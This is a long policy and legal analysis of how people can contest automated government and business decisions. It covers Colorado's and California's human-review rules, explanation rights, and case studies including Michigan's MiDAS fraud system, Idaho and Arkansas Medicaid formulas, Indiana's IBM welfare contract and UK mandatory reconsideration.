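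Time is the element that gets the least attention in the texts. A reviewer with full authority and a complete file cannot use either without enough time to read. The deadlines in Colorado's draft limit how long the applicant waits, so a company could meet every deadline and still give its reviewers only three minutes a case.

### California's appeal exception

California's rules let a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. Taft points out that an opt-out probably requires a second process that works without the software. With the appeal exception, a business can use the software on everyone.

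Many large businesses will find it cheaper to offer an appeal than an opt-out, because only people with a bad result have a reason to appeal. The business, not the applicant, chooses which to offer. An opt-out would let someone with an unusual work history avoid the software from the start, while an appeal helps only if they are rejected and then ask for one.

The rules cover only decisions made without proper human involvement, so the appeal will usually be the first time a person examines the case. The reviewer therefore has to do more than confirm that the software ran correctly, because otherwise the applicant is left with a decision that no person has made.

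### Colorado's draft rules

The August draft separated two remedies. Someone who corrected an error in their data could ask for reconsideration, which meant running the decision process again with the right data. Someone who objected for another reason could ask for a human review. For example, a loan applicant who shares an account with her brother may have nothing to correct, because her balance is accurate. Running the software again would give the same answer, so she needs a human reviewer to read the bank records.

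Under the draft, the reviewer would then decide what kind of review could change the outcome. If the request pointed to a malfunction, such as a transcription error, the review might involve correcting the tool and rerunning the process. If the tool had considered the wrong factors or lacked important information, or if the case was unusual, the reviewer would probably have to consider the evidence the person sent. In one example, software rates a tenant with a perfect payment record as unlikely to pay rent. The reviewer suspects a fault, so the company must audit the software unless it meets a particularly high burden of showing that an audit is not commercially reasonable. If the company cannot fix the fault, the reviewer must decide the case afresh from the evidence.

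This approach makes sense for malfunctions, but in other cases it could let a company avoid looking at the evidence. The reviewer in the department's store card example could stop at the credit score, but that score was a fact supplied to the tool, and perhaps nothing else was relevant to a fixed threshold. An employer might try the same argument with a score the tool produced, claiming that an applicant's CV is irrelevant because the software gave her 64 and the threshold is 70. That argument should fail under the act, because a reviewer who treats the tool's score as final is defaulting to its output.

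The August draft also barred automated decision-making tools from assisting in the review. The reason is that a second model used to check the first may have the same blind spot, and the applicant still gets no human judgement. But a complete ban also stops reviewers from using current AI models to find contradictions in a long file that they would miss when hurried. According to Mondaq, the October draft still barred automated decision-making tools from performing the review, but it let reviewers use other tools solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information.

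The new line between permitted and prohibited tools will be hard to apply. A tool that lists the documents in a file is clearly permitted, and one that recommends upholding the decision is clearly not. A tool that flags a bank letter as inconsistent with the reason for refusal is harder to classify, though it may help the applicant most.

The company would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and explain how it would be handled, and 45 days from receipt to finish the review and reply. Both limits remained in the October draft. Under the August version, the reply had to state the result, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons, which had to address the evidence in the case. For example, if a tenant had sent a letter clearing her of a violation, the landlord would have to explain what difference the letter made, not just write that the software considers rental history.

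Forty-five days is a long wait for someone about to lose a home, so the August draft required a pause "where possible" during human review, and another while a company corrected someone's data. The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), written for employers, lists the pause during data correction among the October requirements but does not mention one during human review. An employee facing dismissal therefore may not be able to count on a pause during review. A pause would do little for a rejected job applicant unless the employer kept the position open.

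Finally, the August draft required a record of each review showing the reviewer's identity, authority and training, when the review took place, what evidence and information about the tool were available, and why the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the result. The timestamps could reveal problems that the deadlines would not, such as one reviewer closing 40 cases in an hour. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who filed a comment on the October draft, argued for records made at the time that show what the reviewer actually considered. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill describes such records as one part of a usable challenge, along with timely access to the grounds of the decision and a reviewer who can change it. A list of available documents is weaker evidence of what the reviewer considered, because the reviewer may never have opened them.

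The final rules adopted in November replace both drafts, so a company setting up its reviews should check the adopted text for its exact duties.

### Do the rules go beyond the act?

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the October draft's rule on human review was more prescriptive than the act. The Chamber reads the act as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the act's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the tool and not default to its output, so rules on those points have a clear basis in the act.

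The Chamber's argument is stronger on matters that the definition does not mention. The act instructs the attorney general to adopt rules that "clarify and implement" the right to review. A deadline easily fits that instruction, since a company could otherwise delay a review until it was useless. So does the ban on steering, because a reviewer who has to follow a manager's wishes lacks real authority to override. An independence requirement is harder to derive from the right to review, since a manager can have full authority, good training and all the evidence while reviewing her own decision. A stay is even harder to derive, because it changes what happens to the person during the review, not how the reviewer works. These two rules would probably be the most vulnerable to a court challenge.

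The Chamber also complained that the department had not published a quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The complaint is reasonable because the rules require separate reviewers, individual reasons and a written record for every case. The burden also depends on how many people ask for a review, which nobody can know before the right exists.

Still, detailed rules have advantages. Under a general standard of "meaningful" involvement, Uber could describe a procedure with human reviewers who were required to agree, and the parties argued for years about whether that was enough. With specific duties, a company knows in advance what it has to do. Violations are also easier to find, because a missing record is quicker to identify than a reviewer's closed mind. This matters when enforcement depends on an attorney general with little staff time for the act. EPIC, the privacy group, considered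 the October draft a positive step but wanted stronger rules. Its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft's provisions would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

Detailed record-keeping requirements can also fail. A company can complete the file for every case but give only standard phrases as reasons, and reviewers who spend most of their time on forms have less time for the evidence. Requiring reasons that address the particular case is therefore more valuable than requiring reviewers to record more things.

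Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the October hearing also disagreed about whether to judge if a review was meaningful by its independence and quality or by whether the outcome changed. The August draft had encouraged the second view by treating a full reversal as an indication that a review was meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer had the power to change the outcome. But a careful reviewer should uphold a correct decision, and a company could reverse a few cases just to look good.

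The number of reversals is useful evidence only if there are enough cases. Suppose 5% of the decisions that reach a reviewer are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, so one review in 40 ends in a reversal. The chance of seeing no reversals is then about 60% in 20 reviews and practically zero in 1,000. A large employer that never reverses a decision should therefore be able to explain why. Under the ICO's guidance, its decisions may count as solely automated if its reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they assessed the cases. A small employer with 20 reviews can only find out whether its reviewers assessed the cases by reading the files.

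## Notice, reasons and access to the record

Even a reviewer with full authority may never learn about a mistake unless someone points it out. Often only the person the decision went against can do that, and she has to know what to dispute. If she doesn't know that an AI system was used, the reasons for the decision or what evidence would change it, she may be unable to appeal effectively.

*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, describes the case of Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter in December 2022. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and Medicaid for her. They qualified, but Texas turned them down, and each time he called, he could not reach anyone who could explain why. Lawyers later traced the denials to the state's automated eligibility system. Without an explanation, Austin could not tell whether to send a payslip,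 correct a date or complain about the software.

### A vague letter and a usable one

Suppose DWP has ended the Universal Credit of the claimant who shares an account with her brother. It could send her this letter:

> We have reviewed your claim and you do not meet the conditions for Universal Credit. We based this decision on the information available to us. If you disagree, you can ask us to look at it again.

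All of this is true, but she might think the problem is her rent or her working hours. If she guesses wrong, she will send the wrong documents, and the official will probably uphold the decision. A usable letter would look more like this:

> We have ended your Universal Credit from 3 March because we count your savings as £17,000 and the limit is £16,000. This was the balance of your joint account (ending 482) on 10 February, and we treated all of it as yours. A computer model selected your claim for review, and a member of staff made the decision. If some of the money belongs to someone else, send us bank statements that show who paid it in. You have until 3 April to ask us to look at this decision again.

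DWP already has every fact in the second letter. The most useful sentence is "We treated all of it as yours", because it reveals the assumption she can disprove. The sentence about the model helps her less, since the balance is correct. It would matter much more if software had miscalculated the figure, as happened in Michigan.

### How Michigan accused people of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. In a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules, known as "logic trees", which came from the agency.

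An accusation began with a discrepancy, for example between the wages an employer reported and the benefits someone had claimed. MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and under the agency's rules, missing the deadline counted as intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

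Sometimes the discrepancy did not exist. If neither the employer nor the claimant supplied weekly wages, the agency spread earnings evenly over a longer period, much as Australia did in Robodebt. Someone who worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest could then appear to have claimed benefits while working. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

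The questionnaire gave claimants little chance to spot such an error. *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, quotes the form's opening: "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim." The form did not identify the question or warn claimants that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. The agency's consultants, CSG, had advised it to make clear that the form concerned fraud, explain the employer's information and state how much money was at stake. The agency adopted a new form that did none of these things.

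After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued three documents. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant. The second, which had the same title and form number, contained the accusation: "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information to obtain benefits". The third demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. The judge held that the questionnaires and the fraud notices were inadequate, and pointed out that adding a basic reason to the questionnaire would have cost the state little.

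### How the notices went unseen

Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to check for messages. Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later because she had not replied. It demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

The agency wrote to Michelle Davison at an old address. The post office returned one notice in November 2014. Davison gave the agency her new address by telephone in December, but it never resent the questionnaire. It sent a fraud finding to the new address in January, but Davison testified that she first learned of the accusation when the government intercepted her tax refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017.

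The notices gave claimants 30 days to appeal but did not mention that they could appeal later for good cause. After 30 days, MiDAS automatically demanded payment, then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could garnish wages. Claimants who called the collections unit about an appeal had to hang up and dial another number, and the head of that unit had no power to stop a collection.

Some claimants probably did see their notices. Records show that someone opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails. Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, acknowledged reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. Better delivery would have helped people like Davison, but claimants still would not have learned what the agency suspected, because the agency left that out of the questionnaire.

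### How many accusations were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS is 93%. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The Contrarian attributes the figure to an audit, as did the claimants' lawsuit, but the claimants' lawyer conceded that the state had never produced such an audit report and that the figure came from news articles about the state's own review. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that an actual audit, in April 2016, found instead that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them.

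A wider review in 2017 is better evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty but had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period. Michigan Public (2017) put the refunds at $20.8 million.

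Human involvement was associated with fewer errors, but a 44% error rate is still terrible. Staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees, so their participation did not necessarily add information. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in this group. In 72%, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5%, the file already contained information that had arrived after the original decision.

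The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't, so a reversal did not prove that someone was innocent. The rates show how many accusations the agency could not support, which is the relevant measure if the agency has to prove fraud.

### The lawsuits and settlements

The Michigan agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The state settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collections under the automated system and review the old findings. It then banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

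Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement in a state case, *Bauserman*, more than eight years after the shutdown. The claimants' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, says in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people could share it. The agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). A 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling had reduced the number eligible.

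The five claimants' federal lawsuit was less successful. In June 2023 an appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and lost money only months or years later. The court contrasted this with *Goldberg*, where the city stopped current payments. It found that no earlier case had clearly established that these notices and appeal rights were insufficient, but did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

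Michigan's problems with notice continued after the automatic findings ended. *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2024) describes a $55 million fund for workers whom the agency had ordered to repay benefits before it could determine whether they had protested or appealed on time. A judge gave the settlement final approval in May 2025 (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*).

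### Idaho's budget formula

People in Michigan could often have disproved the accusation if they had known what it was, while people in Idaho needed to know how a formula worked.

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for services that help adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. The state used a formula to calculate each participant's annual budget from an assessment of their needs. In 2011 many participants received notices that their budgets had been cut sharply, without an adequate explanation. They could appeal, but it is hard to argue that a budget is wrong without knowing how the state calculated it. When their lawyers asked for the formula, the state replied that it was a trade secret.

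The participants sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action brought by the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho on behalf of about 4,000 people. A federal judge blocked the cuts, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015 because the notices were inadequate. The lawsuit also gave the participants' experts access to the formula, and they found that the state had built it from a small set of past records after discarding most of the original data as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that using it to set budgets violated due process. The state later agreed to develop a new one.

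A better letter would not have been enough here, because a participant could have checked every answer in her own assessment, found them all correct and still received an arbitrary budget. Only someone with access to the formula and the data behind it could find the fault, and few people can find it without lawyers and experts.

### What deployers must disclose now

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost about €10 a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually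 applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask for an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, even if a person makes the final decision. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People can ask for it only if they know that the system exists. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It also depends on the act's classification of high-risk systems, so people probably cannot use it before those rules apply in December 2027.

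Colorado's act requires companies to send a disclosure after an adverse decision, even if no one requests it. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, the company would have 30 days to describe the decision, the role of the software and of any human reviewer, and the main reasons. Citing "internal standards or policies" would be too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough.

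Those few words would not help an applicant much on their own, but other parts of the draft would require the company to tell her more. It would have to disclose any score that was a main reason for the result, any fact that led to automatic rejection, and any inference it had relied on. If information was missing, it would have to say what it needed. On request, the applicant could also see all the personal data used in the decision and the name of each source. If she disputed data that the company had obtained elsewhere and could not document, her word would be enough to establish the error.

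The draft also called for delivery by two methods where possible, such as email and post, which would have made Michigan's notices harder to miss. But a message to the last known address would still count as notice, so a company could do what the agency did to Davison without breaking that rule. The department also reads the act as not covering state agencies such as Michigan's.

### Trade secrets

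Most people who appeal need the facts and assumptions used in their own case, not the source code. Disclosure raises fair concerns, because a full explanation could let competitors copy a model that may have taken years to build, and dishonest applicants could learn which answers to give.

The Court of Justice requires a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. This is a sensible compromise, though a regulator's investigation may take longer than a loan applicant can wait.

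Under Colorado's draft, a company could withhold a trade secret from the applicant but had to tell her it was doing so. A developer that withheld information from a deployer had to cite its legal authority and find another way to convey what the act required. The deployer still violated the act if it could not explain how the software had influenced the decision. Article 86 does not mention trade secrets, but it allows exceptions under other EU or national law.

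### Why an explanation may not be enough

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had earned £2,000 more. This is a counterfactual explanation, similar to the information the Court of Justice thought might be sufficient. It helps her challenge the refusal if the bank recorded her income wrongly. If the recorded income is right, she learns how to qualify next year but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

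*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines three common methods of explanation: counterfactuals, estimates of how each factor pushes the score, and sets of facts sufficient for the result. An explanation may conflict with common sense, for instance if it implies that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. The paper proves that, even if common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere among similar cases, so the decision on that applicant may still be correct.

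Evidence that could justify a reversal includes a wrong fact that changes the result when corrected, and disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank could have chosen any of 100 models that perform equally well, and 60 reject an applicant while 40 approve her. Whichever answer her data support, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. If the bank chose among them arbitrarily, there is at least a 40% chance that it chose one of the wrong ones.

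The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning information that the model did not use and that would reverse the decision. The agency pays if the probability that the person qualifies is above a threshold. New evidence is overruling if adding it to the facts the model used moves that probability to the other side of the threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues also state the general result that, if the agency estimates both probabilities as well as the information allows, the expected number of wrong decisions is no higher using X and E than using X alone.

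Suppose 100 claimants have joint accounts with balances above the savings limit, and 40 of them qualify because enough of the money belongs to someone else. The agency pays anyone who is more likely than not to qualify. With only the balance, everyone has a 40% chance, so the agency refuses all 100 and makes 40 mistakes. It then obtains bank records:

| Bank records show | Claimants | Really qualify | Decision with the records | Mistakes |
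|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else paid in much of the money | 50 | 35 | Pay | 15 |
| The claimant paid in nearly all of it | 50 | 5 | Refuse | 5 |

Mistakes fall from 40 to 20. For the claimant whose brother paid in half the money, the records raise her chance of qualifying from 40% to 70%, so they are evidence for overruling the decision.

The result holds for a simple count of mistakes only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose an agency pays only those with more than an 80% chance of qualifying, and 82 of 100 claimants qualify. Without further evidence, it pays everyone and makes 18 wrong payments. If new evidence divides the claimants into 50 people of whom 47 qualify and 50 of whom 35 qualify, the agency refuses the second group and makes 38 mistakes, of which 3 are wrong payments and 35 are wrong refusals. But an 80% threshold implies that a wrong payment is four times as bad as a wrong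 refusal. When wrong payments are given four times the weight, the weighted total falls from 72 to 47.

In practice, an agency rarely knows exactly how much a new document should change the probability. People also tend to send only the evidence that helps them, so a reviewer should ask for the whole bank statement, not just two chosen pages. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works best when both sides want the correct answer. Still, ordinary evidence can matter a lot. Over a fifth of the early Michigan reversals came from new information or from documents that arrived after the decision.

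### A right to test the system

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this evidence. Their case is strongest for new evidence, because Article 22 gives people a right to express their point of view. It is weaker for the results of alternative models, which the regulation doesn't mention.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a right to test a system. A rejected applicant could change some of the inputs, run the system again and use the results in her appeal. The developer would not have to reveal how the model works. For high-risk systems, a licensed representative would run the tests. The proposal answers much of the trade-secret objection, but the number of tests would need a limit because someone with enough results could build a rough copy of the model.

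Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people without access to evidence about the system succeeded in 1 of 11, while people with at least some access succeeded in 101 of 109. This does not show that access caused the difference. Stewart acknowledges that the cases that reach court with evidence are probably unusual, and one researcher did all the classification. In six cases against online platforms, people had full access but still lost because US law shields platforms from liability.

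Testing would have exposed one of the worst faults in MiDAS: some answers on the questionnaire led to a fraud finding even if the claimant denied intent. But Cole would have needed to see her recorded wages to notice that they were identical every week. In Idaho, tests could have shown how different answers changed a budget, but not that the state had thrown out most of the data behind the formula.

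## Appeal routes that escalate a case but cannot change it

A claimant can have a clear decision letter, good evidence and a right to a review, and still never reach anyone who can change the decision. Her case can pass through several people or levels without anyone deciding it again. Four designs often cause this. The staff or chatbot she contacts may only be able to forward her complaint. The organisation may send cases to human reviewers only when its software reports low confidence. The review may repeat the original process. Or she may have to complete one or more internal stages before anyone independent looks at her case.

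### Staff and chatbots who can only forward a complaint

Suppose the claimant with the joint account tells a chatbot that half of the £17,000 belongs to her brother. The chatbot quotes the savings limit, records her complaint and passes it to another team. She then phones, and a call handler adds a second note. This works well if someone on that team reads her explanation and can change the payment. But the chatbot may have filed her complaint under "disputes savings figure". In that case, someone checks the balance, finds it correct and closes the complaint, though nobody has considered whose money it is.

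In its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles, the White House praised customer service chatbots that hand complicated requests to a human support team. But a call handler at a benefits agency often cannot change a payment, whereas a shop's support agent can usually issue a refund. The blueprint also describes a hospital that refused a patient pain medication because its software had confused her records with her dog's. She found the cause herself, but her doctors, who could normally prescribe medication, were afraid to override the system, and she went without it.

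Indiana organised most of its welfare system around staff who could not resolve a case themselves. Justice David (2016) recounts the history in the state supreme court's ruling in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the old system "America's worst welfare system", with high error rates, fraud and very poor service. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies. Applicants had previously met a county caseworker who knew their family's file and was responsible for it. Under the contract, they applied online or through a call centre, and centralised staff processed applications for the whole state. Staff received separate tasks, such as answering a call or scanning a document, and no single employee had to see a case through.

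The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties. In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including wrongly categorised documents, incomplete data, high staff turnover and letters that never reached clients. Problems like these make each other worse. If someone files a payslip in the wrong category, the record shows that the client never sent it, and a call handler reading it can only ask her to send the payslip again. Federal officials had also received complaints about long waits for the call centre to respond, unanswered applications, and benefits lost without proper notice of appeal rights.

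Omega Young, a cancer patient, was one of the people who lost their benefits. The Contrarian reports that the system cut her off for missing a recertification appointment while she was in hospital, and that she won her appeal the day after she died. Someone in Indiana therefore had the power to restore her benefits, but she needed that person months earlier, or a call handler who could keep her case open on proof that she was in hospital.

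In September 2009 the state adopted "Plan B", which returned eligibility decisions to local offices and gave clients more face-to-face contact with staff. It cancelled IBM's contract the next month. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the project had never achieved the expected automation and had already gone back to using caseworkers, while the companies kept missing their target for abandoned calls.

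The call-centre design was one of several causes. Unemployment in Indiana more than doubled during the recession, floods hit the state in 2008, and officials expanded IBM's work 11 times. The court still held IBM responsible, because the contract let the company request changes for such events and it had not done so. In 2019 the Indiana Supreme Court upheld $125 million in direct damages, which compensated the state for the broken contract but did not compensate the people who had lost benefits.

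### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each output, so an organisation can have staff check every output that scores below a set threshold. Suppose an agency's software decides 10,000 claims and gets 400 of them wrong, and the agency sends the 1,000 claims with the lowest scores to its staff.

| Claims | Number | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
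| Least confident, sent to staff | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |
| All the others, which nobody checks | 9,000 | 240 | 2.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

Using the scores to choose which claims to review makes each hour of review four times as productive, since 1,000 claims picked at random would have contained about 40 errors. But even if the staff correct every error in the claims they review, 240 remain, or 60% of the original number. If they catch only half of those errors, 320 remain.

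The scores could be accurate despite the 240 errors. The software is correct on 97.3% of the unchecked claims, so an average confidence of 97.3% for those claims would be exactly right. Checking them all would take 37 or 38 reviews per error found, compared with about six among the claims that staff already check. An agency could reasonably decide that this costs too much.

The claimant with the joint account could easily be among the 240. Her claim looks simple because the balance supplied directly by her bank is above the limit and the software counts all of it as hers. A confidence score measures how clearly the available data point to an answer, so it cannot reflect facts missing from the data, such as her brother's deposits.

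She therefore needs to be able to start a review herself, whatever the score. Suppose 120 of the 240 errors are wrongful refusals or cuts. Some of the people affected will appeal, many with information the software lacked. If the agency accepts their appeals, it can correct some of the high-confidence errors without checking 9,000 claims. If it applies the same filter to appeals, the software will give their claims high scores again, and they will get an automatic refusal.

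The other 120 errors are payments to people who do not qualify, and those people have little reason to appeal. The agency can estimate the number of these errors by checking a random sample. A sample of 500 unchecked claims would contain about 13 errors, counting both kinds. That is enough to show roughly how large the problem is, though correcting those errors would not fix it.

The effect of a given threshold is also hard to predict. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. Eight versions of the set-up, which used the same model with different instructions or output formats, had nearly the same accuracy (68.2% to 70.3%). Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging any output with a score below 0.99 for human review.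 The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs in one version and 41.0% in another.

In the default version, the rule flagged 36% of the outputs for review. Accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall, so the scores were informative, but the rule still missed about a third of the model's disagreements with the human coders. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs and missed nearly all the disagreements.

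That last result may partly reflect how Yorke extracted the scores, because the procedure could read a score from before the model's final answer. Sorting questions by topic is also a different task from deciding claims, and the human coders may sometimes have been wrong. The experiment therefore cannot predict how many claims a benefits agency would miss. But it shows that a change in the instructions can remove most of the human review while the threshold and the accuracy stay almost the same, so a manager who monitored only accuracy would not notice.

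An agency could instead run several versions of a model and send staff the cases where the versions disagree. In Yorke's experiment, this would have sent 291 questions to people. It would have missed 191 questions where all eight versions agreed on a label but the human coders chose a different one. The versions shared a model, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

### Running the same process again

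A review can also fail because it repeats the original decision. The claimant's balance is correct, so running the software on it again would give the same answer. Sending her case back to the office that ended her claim has the same weakness unless someone gives the office new evidence or tells it to ask who owns the money.

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people live at home. Before 2016, nurses assessed each person with an electronic tool but could use their own judgement in awarding hours of care. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the Department of Human Services then merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and took that discretion away. Nurses still assessed people, but an algorithm determined the result by putting each person into a "resource utilization group"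 based on their diagnosis and their answers about their needs. Most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, with exceptions for those who met special criteria, such as relying on a machine to breathe. The two earlier programmes had allowed up to 48 and 56 hours.

The nurses could still affect the result through the answers they recorded, but they could not add hours when a client plainly needed more help than the group allowed. An appeal to a hearing officer has the same limit if the officer must apply the formula. The officer can correct a wrong answer, which may move the person into a group with more hours. But if every answer is right, the officer cannot award more hours on the basis of need, even to someone who truthfully describes lying in bed for hours without help.

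Kevin De Liban, a lawyer with Legal Aid of Arkansas, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the cuts reduced most people's care from about eight hours a day to about five. The disabled people who sued the state in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017) alleged an average cut of 43%. Both figures come from the state's opponents, but the new limit alone would have reduced care for most people who had been getting the old maximum.

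The people who sued got relief by challenging the rule itself. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the formula in 2017, and in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using it until it had properly adopted the rule. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services website, the judge found that the public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the new assessment method. The ruling therefore did not address whether the formula gave people enough care. Within days the department adopted an emergency rule to keep using the formula. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state supreme court later overturned the contempt finding 5–2.

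Legal Aid suggested that nurses could decide the hours again in the meantime. The department asked the federal Medicaid agency, which pays about 70% of the programme's cost, whether it could do this. George Failla, an official at the agency, said it could not, because the agency had not approved another method and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the state had asked a slanted question and that federal rules did not require an algorithm. By mid-June 870 applications were waiting, and 1,360 people were due for their annual assessment.

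The nurses had to follow the department's formula, and the department said it could not depart from the federal approval. A client who escalated her case would have heard a new reason at each level why that office could not give her more hours.

Arkansas later replaced the formula. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the old formula, reports that the new system found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. The advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

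### Mandatory reconsideration in the UK

The British claimant is better off in one respect, because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) official who carries out her mandatory reconsideration can change her payment. But she cannot appeal to the independent tribunal until DWP finishes the reconsideration, which has no deadline.

The fullest figures cover Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled people in England and Wales with extra living costs. A DWP case manager decides each claim, usually after a health assessment by a contractor, so the figures are about the appeal route, not AI. According to DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), the claimant has a month to request a reconsideration by phone or post, though DWP may accept a late request for a good reason. An official then reviews the whole case, including the assessor's report and any new evidence, and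 may contact the claimant.

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that the department received 74,000 requests for internal review in the three months to April 2026 and completed 91,000. The department changed the award in 26% of the completed cases, excluding those that claimants withdrew. The internal stage therefore changed more than 20,000 awards in three months without a tribunal hearing.

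Reconsideration has also become faster, although the median time of 43 days for new claims in April is still a long wait for someone whose main income has stopped. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, the median was 87 days for October 2025 and 79 days for January 2026, and the improvement coincided with an increase in decision-making staff. In October 2026 there were still 71,000 unfinished reconsiderations for PIP and 88,500 for Universal Credit, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

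DWP often changes its decision only after the claimant appeals. For PIP decisions made between 2021 and 2025 after an assessment of a new or transferred claim, DWP changed the award in 16% of completed reconsiderations. Claimants lodged appeals after 34% of completed reconsiderations, and in 19% of those appeals DWP changed the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. For reviews of existing awards, it did so in 45% of appeals. DWP had the power to make these changes during reconsideration. New evidence may explain some of them, but an official might have obtained that evidence earlier by asking for it.

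In 2019, DWP staff began contacting claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to collect more evidence. The share of decisions they changed rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The size of the rise suggests that officials had been upholding many decisions because they lacked information that claimants could supply, although this was not a controlled experiment and the share has since fallen back.

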